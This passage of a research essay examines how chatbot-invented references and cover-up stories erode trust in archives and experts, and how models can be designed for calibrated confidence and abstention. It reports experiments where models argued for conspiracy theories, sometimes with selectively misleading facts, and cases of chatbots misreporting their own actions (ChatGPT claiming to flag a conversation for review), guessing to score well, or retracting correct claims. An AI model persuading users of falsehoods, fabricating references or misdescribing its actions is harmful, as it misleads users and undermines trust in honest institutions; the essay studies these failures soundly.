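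But Butzer deals only with warnings that mention disagreement. Begby also describes warnings that discredit the people who will disagree. A cover-up story is a warning of this kind, and it can make a denial weaker evidence. If a chatbot says that, to protect somebody, the archivist will deny that the letter exists, and the user has good reason to believe this, her denial is equally likely whether or not the letter exists, so he can reasonably stay at 90%.

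However, the user usually believes the warning because the chatbot said so, which is also why he believes in the letter. By Begby's first premise, anything that makes the chatbot less trustworthy about the letter also makes it less trustworthy about the archivist. If the archivist can show him that the archive has never used reference numbers of the form the chatbot gave, he has reason to doubt both the letter and the warning.

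### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also argue against cover-up stories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 American adults to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the theory with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. The table shows the average change in points.

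| Experiment | Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, models that were free to lie were about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking it. But debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguments in favour of the theory moved 7% that far.

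A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theory and produced arguments against it, which lowered belief by 14 points. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. These figures show how a model can affect belief when it is instructed to persuade, but nobody had told ChatGPT to persuade Brooks of anything. The figures do not show how often chatbots promote conspiracies unprompted.

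Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them nearly unchanged. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try. In the others, it could still raise belief by selecting true but misleading facts. A chatbot could raise suspicion of an archive in the same way, by dwelling on the files that archives lawfully keep closed.

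After participants had heard the case for a theory, the researchers told them when the model had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. Participants got this correction straight away, so nobody knows how long the induced belief would have lasted without it. The two-month result from 2024 covers only beliefs that a chatbot had weakened. Participants also had little reason to doubt the correction, as with the feedback in the reliance experiments, whereas a patron may already be suspicious of the archivist.

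People who said they trusted AI more were more easily persuaded in either direction, while frequent users of AI were less easily persuaded. Political views and age made no reliable difference. In the first experiment, people's trust in AI rose slightly more after a model had promoted a conspiracy theory than after it had debunked one. The paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments found the reverse, so the effect on trust is unclear.

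The last experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments in favour, it rose by at most 9 points, even with the models that had raised private belief most. Someone convinced by a chatbot that an archive is hiding a file may therefore say nothing in public, and the archive may never find out.

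## Whether one dispute lowers trust in an institution

A patron who is told that an archive has no letter from a factory inspector, and privately decides that the archive is wrong, could disbelieve the archivist about that letter and still rely on the catalogue. He could decide that she is bad at finding things and ask for her colleague next time, or he could decide that she lied. He could also stop relying on the archive for anything, including matters that nobody disputes. People call all of these a "loss of trust", but only the last is distrust of the institution.

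Psychologists commonly divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (caring about others' interests) and integrity (being honest and keeping to principles). *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, which uses this division, points out that someone may trust a scientific expert without trusting science in general, or the reverse. Distrust of one archivist therefore need not extend to the archive.

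People tend to think more highly of experts' ability than of their integrity. *‘Follow the science’* cites studies in which the public rated scientists' competence above their honesty or their concern for others. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* found that competence mattered about equally for trust in every kind of scientist, but morality mattered more for those who work on contentious subjects. If the same is true of archives, people will question an archive's honesty more readily if it holds wartime papers than if it holds factory inspectors' letters.

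### Why suspected dishonesty spreads further than suspected error

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why one dishonest act damages a reputation more than one poor performance. Even competent people fail sometimes, so a single failure is weak evidence of incompetence. But most people believe that only a dishonest person behaves dishonestly, so they take a single lie as strong evidence of dishonesty.

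Bayes' rule gives the same result if those beliefs are roughly right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patron thinks there is a 5% chance that the archivist is dishonest, and that dishonest archivists lie in 20% of their replies and honest ones in 0.1%. If he catches her in a lie, the chance that she is dishonest rises to 91%. Suppose he also thinks there is a 5% chance that she is incompetent, and that incompetent archivists overlook 30% of files and competent ones 10%. If he catches her overlooking a file, the chance that she is incompetent rises only to 14%.

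But few patrons catch an archivist in a lie. After one denial, the patron who trusted both the chatbot and the archive should put the chance of concealment at 4.6%. If he treats that as the chance that the archivist lied to him, his estimate of the chance that she is dishonest rises from 5% to about 8%. A passing suspicion should therefore do little harm, and most of the damage should come from patrons who become convinced that an archivist lied.

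A lie also gives the patron reason to doubt more of what she says than a bad search would. She may be bad at finding letters and still be excellent with maps, but if she lies to protect the archive, she might do so on any subject. If her colleagues knew about the lie, the patron has reason to doubt them too.

Scientists' citations offer some evidence that suspicion spreads to people who did nothing wrong. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied more than 1,100 retracted biomedical papers. They compared 60,000 earlier papers on closely related subjects with 110,000 others from the same journals. After a retraction, the related papers' citation rate fell by 6% on average. The fall was much larger when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct rather than an honest mistake. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger found a similar difference for individuals. Eminent scientists suffered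 a harsher penalty than lesser-known ones after fraud, but not after honest mistakes.

Some of this reaction may be good judgment, because a field that contained a fraud may have less left to discover, as Azoulay acknowledges in MIT News' *Should scientists handle retractions differently?* But company scientists, who presumably worry less about their academic reputation, reacted much less to the retractions. This suggests that some academics were avoiding the stigma as well as the bad science. Citations are also only a rough measure of trust, and library patrons may react differently from biomedical researchers.

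### What studies of AI have measured

Librarians have described a noticeable loss of trust caused by invented titles, according to heise's *AI*, a German news report on the ICRC notice. The report gives no measurement and doesn't specify whom people trusted less. No published study appears to have followed people from a chatbot's fabrication, through an expert's denial, to a later measurement of trust in the expert's institution.

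*Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (BBC and Ipsos, 2025) reports a British survey in which 2,000 adults saw a news summary containing an AI assistant's mistake. Half of them also read that journalists had checked the summary and found errors. When people learned of the errors, the share who disagreed that they trusted AI to summarise the news rose by 11 percentage points. The survey did not measure whether the correction also changed trust in the journalists.

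The same survey suggests another way AI errors could harm an institution. When researchers asked who was to blame for a mistake in an AI summary, 20% chose the technology, 18% the company that provides it and 13% the news organisation named in the summary. On a differently worded question, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible. One participant who saw the BBC's name on a faulty summary said it "almost makes me not want to believe the sources". Someone who reacts this way trusts the broadcaster less without believing the fabrication or suspecting a cover-up. The BBC has an interest in this finding, and opinions about blame don't measure lost trust.

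Other studies measure trust in only one of the two parties or do not involve a dispute. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found that students trusted ChatGPT less for producing citations than for most other tasks, but their trust in its citations was the best single predictor of their overall trust in it. A librarian who exposes an invented reference might therefore damage the chatbot's reputation more than the library's, though a correlation cannot establish that. In the Sichuan hospital experiment, Chen and colleagues recorded patients' satisfaction and compliance, but a satisfied patient may still distrust the hospital.

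### What experiments with conspiracy claims add

The best evidence that suspicion can spread between institutions predates chatbots. Einstein and Glick (2015), in *How exposure to conspiracy theories can reduce trust in government*, had Americans read a news article about the economy that included a claim by Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric. Welch claimed that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had manipulated its figures for political reasons during the 2012 election campaign. A credible source in the article calmly rebutted the claim. People who read this article trusted several government institutions, including some only indirectly connected to the claim, less than people who had not read it.

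The drop disappeared among readers who first had to say whether they believed Welch. Einstein and Glick think that the question changed how people responded. If so, asking library patrons whether they suspect a cover-up may hide the loss of trust that the survey is meant to measure.

Readers of this article had seen an accusation and a reply without being in the dispute themselves, as X users did when others accused Libération of faking a photograph from Gaza. Unlike a patron's angry email to an archivist, public accusations like that one have an audience, and they may do more harm through the people who read them than through the few who make them.

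Distrust does not always spread to every institution. In another online experiment, *Trust Nobody*, Americans read conspiracy theories unrelated to American politics. This lowered their trust in American sources of information, but the researchers detected no effect on their opinion of politicians' performance or of political institutions. The Welch claim accused a government agency, which may be why it damaged trust in government. The result is more worrying for libraries and news agencies because their job is to provide information.

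The debunking experiments showed that chatbots can also reduce suspicion. *Just the Facts* (2026) finds that chatbot debunking works even for people who trust AI less than most. Their belief in a conspiracy theory ended 11.3 points lower than that of similar people in a control group. Heavy chatbot use therefore does not necessarily make people more suspicious of institutions.

Researchers could test the whole process by having a chatbot give some people a real reference and others an invented one. A librarian would then search for each reference and report truthfully. The researchers would ask participants about the librarian's skill and honesty, the library, and a few unrelated institutions before the exchange, just after it, and a month later. Following Einstein and Glick, they would ask only some participants about a cover-up. The experiment would be cheap and more informative than another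 survey of librarians' impressions.

### Other reasons why chatbot users might distrust institutions

Even if surveys found that heavy users of chatbots distrust libraries, the distrust might have come first, because people who dislike asking librarians have more reason to ask a chatbot. Suppose half of a population distrusts libraries and chatbots have changed nobody's mind. If 30% of the distrustful half and 20% of the other half use chatbots, then 60% of chatbot users will distrust libraries, compared with 47% of non-users.

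*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed ChatGPT and DeepSeek users in China about their trust in chatbots and in the central government. A single survey can show whether the two kinds of trust are correlated, but not which came first. To find that out, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, beginning before they started using chatbots.

Trust also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. *The New American Mythology*, by the American polling firm Change Research, describes a steady decline in trust in the US government since a brief rise after the 11 September attacks. By 2025, only 37% of voters trusted the federal government on domestic issues. Most of that decline came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Trust can also rise quickly. According to *An anchor in troubled times*, the share of Germans surveyed who agreed that they trusted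 scientists because scientists work by rules and standards rose from 55% in September 2019 to 64% in November 2020, during the pandemic. A study comparing trust before and after chatbots arrived would have to separate their effect from changes as large as these.

### When institutions publish the fabrications themselves

In 2025, special editions of the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with books they had not written. The freelancer who compiled it told 404 Media that he had used AI without checking the result.

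The accounting and consulting firm KPMG made a similar mistake in a report on how companies use AI. Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026) recounts that KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, after the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that its claims about them were wrong. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero judged only 5 of the report's 45 citations accurate. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or invented details but seemed to refer to a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. For instance, KPMG cited a railway company's 2019 press release as evidence that the company was using AI agents, but the press release does not mention AI. GPTZero sells a tool for finding such citations, so it gains from alarming people about them, but the organisations' denials don't depend on its tool.

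AI hallucinations have also embarrassed institutions other than KPMG. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes invented citations in several PwC reports, and *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) covers five cases involving governments.

Readers can reasonably trust these publishers less, because nobody checked the text properly. This is a failure of competence, but it becomes a question of honesty if a publisher claims to have checked when it has not, or denies the mistake after learning of it. A newspaper's carelessness gives a patron little reason to distrust a librarian who had no part in the list and has searched the catalogues.

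The patron may see it differently. If he asks a chatbot about one of the invented novels and it repeats the newspaper's description, he seems to have two sources against the librarian's one. But the newspaper got the title from an AI and the chatbot got it from the newspaper, so together they are no more reliable than the AI's original invention.

KPMG's claims spread in the same way. GPTZero found that trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had reported on them, and that ChatGPT and Gemini were citing the report. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls such repetitions "secondary hallucinations" in The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. A careful user who read in ChatGPT that UBS was using an AI system could have looked up the source and found a real report from a famous firm. If UBS then denied the claim, the user might well have thought the bank had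 reasons to be secretive about its technology. That suspicion would be mistaken, but more reasonable than the patron's about the inspector's letter.

Withdrawing a report can also look like suppression to someone who kept a copy. Azoulay and his co-authors recommend that journals explain each retraction in detail and distinguish honest mistakes from misconduct. A newspaper or consulting firm could do the same by replacing the withdrawn report with a page that lists the false claims and explains how they got into the report.

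### How institutions reply, and what a user can check

A good reply gives users a reason to believe it even if they do not already trust the institution. A plain denial of concealment does not do this, because an archive that was hiding a file would also deny it. The ICRC's notice includes such a denial, and two experiments by Kim and colleagues give some support for including it. In these experiments, trust recovered better when people denied a charge of dishonesty than when they apologised for it, especially if later evidence cleared them.

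However, those people were answering an accusation, whereas many readers of the ICRC's notice will never have suspected anything. In Einstein and Glick's experiment, an accusation lowered trust even when a good rebuttal accompanied it, so the ICRC's denial might make some readers suspect a cover-up for the first time. Nobody has tested this. The notice is more persuasive where it lists other explanations, such as an incomplete citation, and directs readers to the ICRC's online catalogue and to published scholarship that cites the ICRC's archives. A suspicious reader may dismiss the catalogue as the ICRC's own work, but outside historians wrote the scholarship, and the reader can look for the document in their footnotes.

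The Hagley Museum and Library asks researchers to check anything an AI tells them before they write in. McQuirter points them to the library's inventories of archival collections, its catalogue, its digitised material and its database of museum objects. A researcher who finds nothing there discovers the problem without having to dispute it with a librarian. Because all four sources belong to Hagley, checking them will be less help to people who don't trust the library. It also cannot show whether the library holds a letter that isn't listed.

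A better reply, which Emilia Marcyk described to WKAR, names the place where a real article would be. For a journal article, that is usually the issue's table of contents, which the patron can open himself and which comes from the publisher rather than the library. Marcyk also admits that she cannot prove the article doesn't exist. A patron might think she is hiding something, but the admission is accurate, and claiming certainty would damage his trust more if the article turned up. Whether patrons believe this reply more than a flat "no" is also untested.

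The Library of Virginia says that invented citations send its staff on long searches that find nothing. It plans to ask users to disclose when a reference came from AI, and to limit how long staff spend checking. Disclosure should help because a librarian who knows that a reference came from AI can explain why it may be invented. Asking on the form that everyone fills in would probably offend patrons less than asking them about ChatGPT after a failed search.

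The time limit is reasonable, but it makes a failed search weaker evidence that the file doesn't exist. Suppose a full search would find 70% of existing files and a short one 40%. A patron who was 90% sure the file existed should still be 73% sure after a full search fails, and 84% sure after a short one. If disclosing that the reference came from an AI reminds him that perhaps only a quarter of such references are real, he should be only 17% sure even after the short search. The library should therefore report what it searched and for how long, and offer him a way to continue on his own. "We found nothing in the catalogue or the two most likely inventories, and these are the ones we did not open" is limited, but more useful to him than "We cannot help with AI-generated requests", which gives him no evidence about the file and could easily sound like an excuse.

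Not answering at all is probably worse. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, in which declining to comment was a poor response to suspicion of either dishonesty or incompetence. Silence does not deny guilt, as a denial would, or promise improvement, as an apology would. An archive with too many requests would do better to send a standard reply than none, provided the reply includes something the user can check.

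Librarians may also be tempted to avoid the argument. A commenter on the technology forum Slashdot suggests telling difficult patrons that the computer cannot find the book right now, that it may be misfiled, and that they should come back another day. This might prevent a dispute, but it tells the patron that the book exists. If he later learns that the librarian knew it didn't, he will have caught her in a lie, which damages trust far more than a failed search.

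An institution that published a fabrication has a different task, because the accusation is true. Kim and colleagues found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial when the failure was one of competence or when later evidence proved the accused person guilty. In May 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" for citations to non-existent studies in a government health report. Anyone could search for the studies, so the explanation gave people reason to conclude that the government was dishonest as well as careless. KPMG's spokesperson, quoted by Going Concern, said that the firm expects its people to follow its AI guidelines, including human checks of content and sources. The quoted statement did not identify the false claims.

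Promises to reform have mixed effects on trust. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that researchers who criticised their own work and promised reforms seemed more trustworthy to the public. But it also cites an experiment in which people trusted psychology less after hearing about planned reforms, perhaps because they had assumed that psychologists already worked that way. Readers may likewise trust a newspaper less after it announces that it will now check whether the books on its reading lists exist.

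Most of this advice comes from experiments about job candidates, politicians and scientists, and none of it from a library's correspondence with its users. A large library could test the advice by emailing users one of two truthful replies at random, one with a plain denial and the other with a link to the place where the item should be. It could then count how many people opened the link, wrote back to argue or asked the library for something else within the year.

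## Designing models so that trust in them is calibrated

Libraries and archives can respond only after someone asks them for a document that a chatbot invented, but developers can act earlier by building models that invent fewer references and show how sure they are of the ones they give. A *calibrated model* is one whose expressed confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the references it gives with 90% confidence exist. People who use a calibrated model may still lack *calibrated trust*, which is reliance on a source that rises and falls with its actual reliability on the kind of question asked.

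### A calibrated model with badly calibrated users

Suppose a model gives 200 archival references, marking 100 of them "90% sure" and the other 100 "30% sure". If 90 of the first group and 30 of the second are real, the model is perfectly calibrated.

A user who ignores the percentages and treats every reference as 90% reliable will expect 180 documents, get 120, and send archivists looking for 80 that do not exist. Another user has heard that chatbots make things up, so she discards the whole list and loses 120 real documents. Someone with calibrated trust would request the first batch and look for the second in a catalogue before asking an archivist.

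People can also have calibrated trust in an uncalibrated model. A librarian who has learned that a chatbot is right about a quarter of the time when it says "definitely" can still use it for leads.

A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on some kinds of question. The chatbot in the earlier example was right 96% of the time overall but only 25% of the time about obscure archival references. If it expressed 96% confidence in every answer, it would pass a calibration test that pooled all its answers but be far too confident about those references. Developers therefore have to test calibration separately for each kind of question.

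Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the accuracy of the answers better. So a model's internal calibration helps readers only if its wording reflects that confidence.

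### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces fabrications to two stages of training. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Roughly, a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate at sorting true from false. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as how to spell a word. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a birthday only once has little evidence to learn it from. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly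 once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. A letter that appears in one online inventory and nowhere else is a similar case.

Such errors are not inevitable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would make none. In the second stage of training, developers could teach a model to *abstain*, meaning to decline to answer or say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

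They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the test's instructions. If the test wants answers only when the model is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. With probability p of being right, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table applies this to a model deciding whether to give a reference.

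| Chance that the reference is real | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The right penalty for a mistake depends on how much harm it does. If a real reference saves a patron an hour and an invented one wastes three hours between the patron and an archivist, the model should give a reference only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to set penalties by real-world harm, because the harm varies with the user and the task. They would rather state a somewhat arbitrary confidence threshold openly and check whether the model answers only when its confidence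 is above it. They call this *behavioural calibration*. It also means the model doesn't have to tell users its numerical confidence, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a fabrication. The paper argues that adding one more test of hallucination would do little while all the others reward guessing.

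Scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a plausible invention can be rated above an honest admission of uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. If the proof is right, developers can't promise a model that never hallucinates, but the proof doesn't determine how often a model should guess. The same review notes evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Selective abstention requires such signals, so this evidence makes it a realistic aim.

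Web search reduces the number of questions on which a model has to guess, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards an invented one.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, has adopted something close to this proposal. In October 2026 it released a version of its general index that bases 10% of a model's score on accuracy in a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding wrong guesses on that test.

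Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 50% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were false.

The rate varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. We can use the firm's published scores to estimate what the last three models did with every 100 questions.

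| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Share of full answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

Claude Opus 5.5 got the most questions right and also the most wrong. Which model serves a user best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does none, Opus scores highest. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon has the highest net score, at about 44, against 42 for Argon and 13 for Opus. Argon would overtake Carbon only if a wrong answer did about four times as much harm as a right one did good.

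Developers can quickly raise or lower these rates. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed more often.

The new index gives developers some reason to lower the rate. For a model with Carbon's scores, one more guess would raise its index score only if the guess were more than about 58% likely to be right. But AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of the index, and many of the other tests give no credit for abstaining.

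AA-Omniscience also leaves out much of what matters at a reference desk. According to Artificial Analysis, models answer the test's 3,000 questions without tools, and another AI model grades the answers. An assistant that can search a catalogue might do far better on archival references, or might rely on a bad web page. The rate does not record how confident a wrong answer sounded, so a cautious guess and a flat assertion can count the same. A model that never answered would have a perfect rate of 0%. The test also ends with the first answer, so it cannot show what a model does when a user reports that a librarian disagrees.

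### What users do with silence, hedges and links

When a model declines to answer a question, users may trust its other answers more, or they may find it less useful and stop listening. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, from October 2026, suggests that the effect depends on how expert users feel. In the experiment, 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, with help from an AI adviser. The adviser showed some participants "No advice available" for two of the earlier decisions and gave the others advice every time. The researchers then compared how often people in each group switched to the adviser's recommendation on the last two decisions.

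| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated expertise | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The fall among the non-experts could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses is too large for that. Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a loss of interest in the advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time at first and 41% later, while those whose adviser sometimes abstained accepted it 61% of the time at first and 67% later.

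The researchers think constant advice tires confident people because they have to compare every recommendation with their own view. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that the lower effort accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-point gap, so most of the gap needs another explanation.

The advice in this experiment was always sound. Participants had read that the AI would advise when it judged its input beneficial, but it actually abstained at random. The experiment measures how people react to silence but not the main benefit of abstention, which is that the remaining advice should be better. Participants counted as "experts" if they thought well of their own financial skills, and their actual accuracy did not predict how they responded. A historian who uses chatbots every week might keep listening to one that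 sometimes declines to answer, while a student with an essay due may ask another chatbot.

A model can also answer while saying that it is unsure, though the wording seems to matter. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People still accepted some wrong answers even when they saw the first-person hedges.

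Other evidence on hedging is less encouraging. Also in 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong, so users lose little information by ignoring the confidence such models express.

Hedges can do harm when people treat them as a reason to reject an answer. If 70% of a model's hedged answers are right, and a user would otherwise guess correctly half the time, ignoring those answers lowers the user's accuracy on those questions by 20 percentage points. Hedges can also push people toward the wrong judgment, as they did with dubious headlines in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. A hedge such as "I remember the title but haven't found it in a catalogue" is more useful than "I'm not certain"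 because it shows the reader which part to check.

Links to sources should help more, because users can open them, but in a 2025 experiment by Yifan Ding and colleagues, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. This doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, since people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check, but it is what we would expect if citations mainly reassure people who never open them. Invented references probably reassure people in the same way.

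In another 2025 experiment, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, the 308 participants relied less on a model's wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The two experiments' results can both hold if links help people who use them and only impress the rest. A developer should therefore have the software open each link before displaying it, as in Rao and colleagues' test, and quote the passage that supports the claim so that the reader doesn't have to look for it.

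### When the user comes back from the archive

Calibrated trust is most fragile after an expert has contradicted the model. Suppose a patron wants a factory inspector's letter from 1923. The chatbot describes the letter and says it is in box 14, but it has generated the reference from its training alone, without checking a catalogue. The patron later returns to the conversation and writes that the archivist searched and could not find the letter.

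The chatbot could insist, "The letter is in box 14. Ask them to look again." Repeating the claim doesn't support it, and it invites the patron to blame the archivist's search when the chatbot has no evidence that the search was poor.

The chatbot could give in and reply, "You're right, I apologise. That letter does not exist." But neither the patron nor the archivist said that; the archivist reported only a failed search. A model that retracts whatever a user disputes will also retract true claims. In Kumar and Chopra's tests, most models often gave up correct answers when a supposedly verified source contradicted them. If a model is about as likely to retract a true claim as a false one, its retraction is no evidence about whether the letter exists. A patron who notices this may reasonably conclude that the chatbot was only being polite, and go on believing in the letter.

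A third reply might be, "Archives sometimes restrict sensitive material, and staff may not be free to tell you about it." The first half is true, which makes the reply harder to fault than a plain falsehood. But the chatbot has no evidence that this archive restricted this letter, and it doesn't mention its own error, which is a much more likely explanation. In the earlier calculation, even a patron who began with 95% trust in the chatbot should have thought fabrication ten times as likely as concealment. The reply also gives him a reason to discount whatever the archivist writes next.

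A better reply would put the chatbot's own error first and say how to check:

> "I may have made this reference up. I didn't check the archive's catalogue before giving it to you, and I have no page that lists the letter. A search can miss a letter in a poorly described box, so you could ask which inventories the archivist searched and whether the archive uses box numbers in this format. If you read about the letter in a book, its footnote is a better guide than my reference."

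This reply corrects the main cause of the problem, the patron's initial estimate of how reliable the reference was. If he had known that only a quarter of such references are real, the archivist's denial would have left him 98% sure that the chatbot had invented the letter, and he would have put the chance of concealment at about 0.2% instead of 4.6%. The correction works even if he trusts the archivist no more than he did before.

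If a user asks about restricted files, the chatbot should say that archives close some records and suggest checking the catalogue for them.

A chatbot's account of its own actions can also be fabricated. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that it had flagged their conversation for human review, which it could not do. The software should therefore base a statement like "I did not look in the catalogue" on its record of which pages the model opened, and let the patron see that record.

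Software could also test the reference before the model replies by asking the model for the letter's location several times in separate conversations. Kalai and colleagues note that researchers can use inconsistent answers to detect hallucinations. If the location changes from box 14 to box 3 and then to box 212, the model is probably guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 was when asked for Kalai's birthday. A consistent answer would prove less, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

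### When the archivist is wrong

A model that always said its reference was wrong after a failed search would be no better calibrated than one that always said it was right. Suppose the chatbot found the letter by opening an entry in the archive's online catalogue, and that 95% of the references it finds this way are real. The archivist's search finds 70% of the files that exist. Out of 1,000 such references, her searches will miss 285 real letters and find nothing for the 50 that don't exist, so after a failed search the letter is still 85% likely to exist. If the chatbot had cited the letter from memory, and the reference had a 25% chance of being real before the search, the figure would be 9%.

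In the first case, the chatbot should give the patron the catalogue entry and suggest that he send it to the archivist, while allowing that the entry may be out of date. If it instead named its own error as the likely cause, it would mislead him most of the time. No one has to take the chatbot's word, because the archivist can open the entry and find out whether she searched under the wrong number or the catalogue is wrong.

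GPT-6 Astra exposed errors in specialists' physics solutions. An overly deferential model, trained to apologise whenever an expert disagreed, might have withdrawn its correct results, and nobody would have had a reason to recheck the solutions. When a physicist disagrees, a model should show its calculation and identify the step where the two answers differ.

When someone disputes a model's claim, its reply should depend mainly on what evidence it has, and only partly on who is disagreeing. An archivist's failed search is strong evidence against a reference the model recalled from memory, but much weaker evidence against an entry it found in her own catalogue.

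Naming a likely error can do harm even when it is justified. When the chatbot gives references from memory, 9% of the letters that the archivist fails to find are real, and some patrons will give up on them after reading that the chatbot may have invented the reference. The reply should therefore include the advice on how to check. It should not insist that the letter exists, because that would send patrons back to the archive for nothing in the other 91% of cases. How real patrons would respond to the four replies is unknown. A developer could find out by assigning the replies at random in an experiment and asking participants afterwards what they believed about the letter and the archivist.

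### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under the constitution, being calibrated is part of being honest. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where it matters, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Its confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies.

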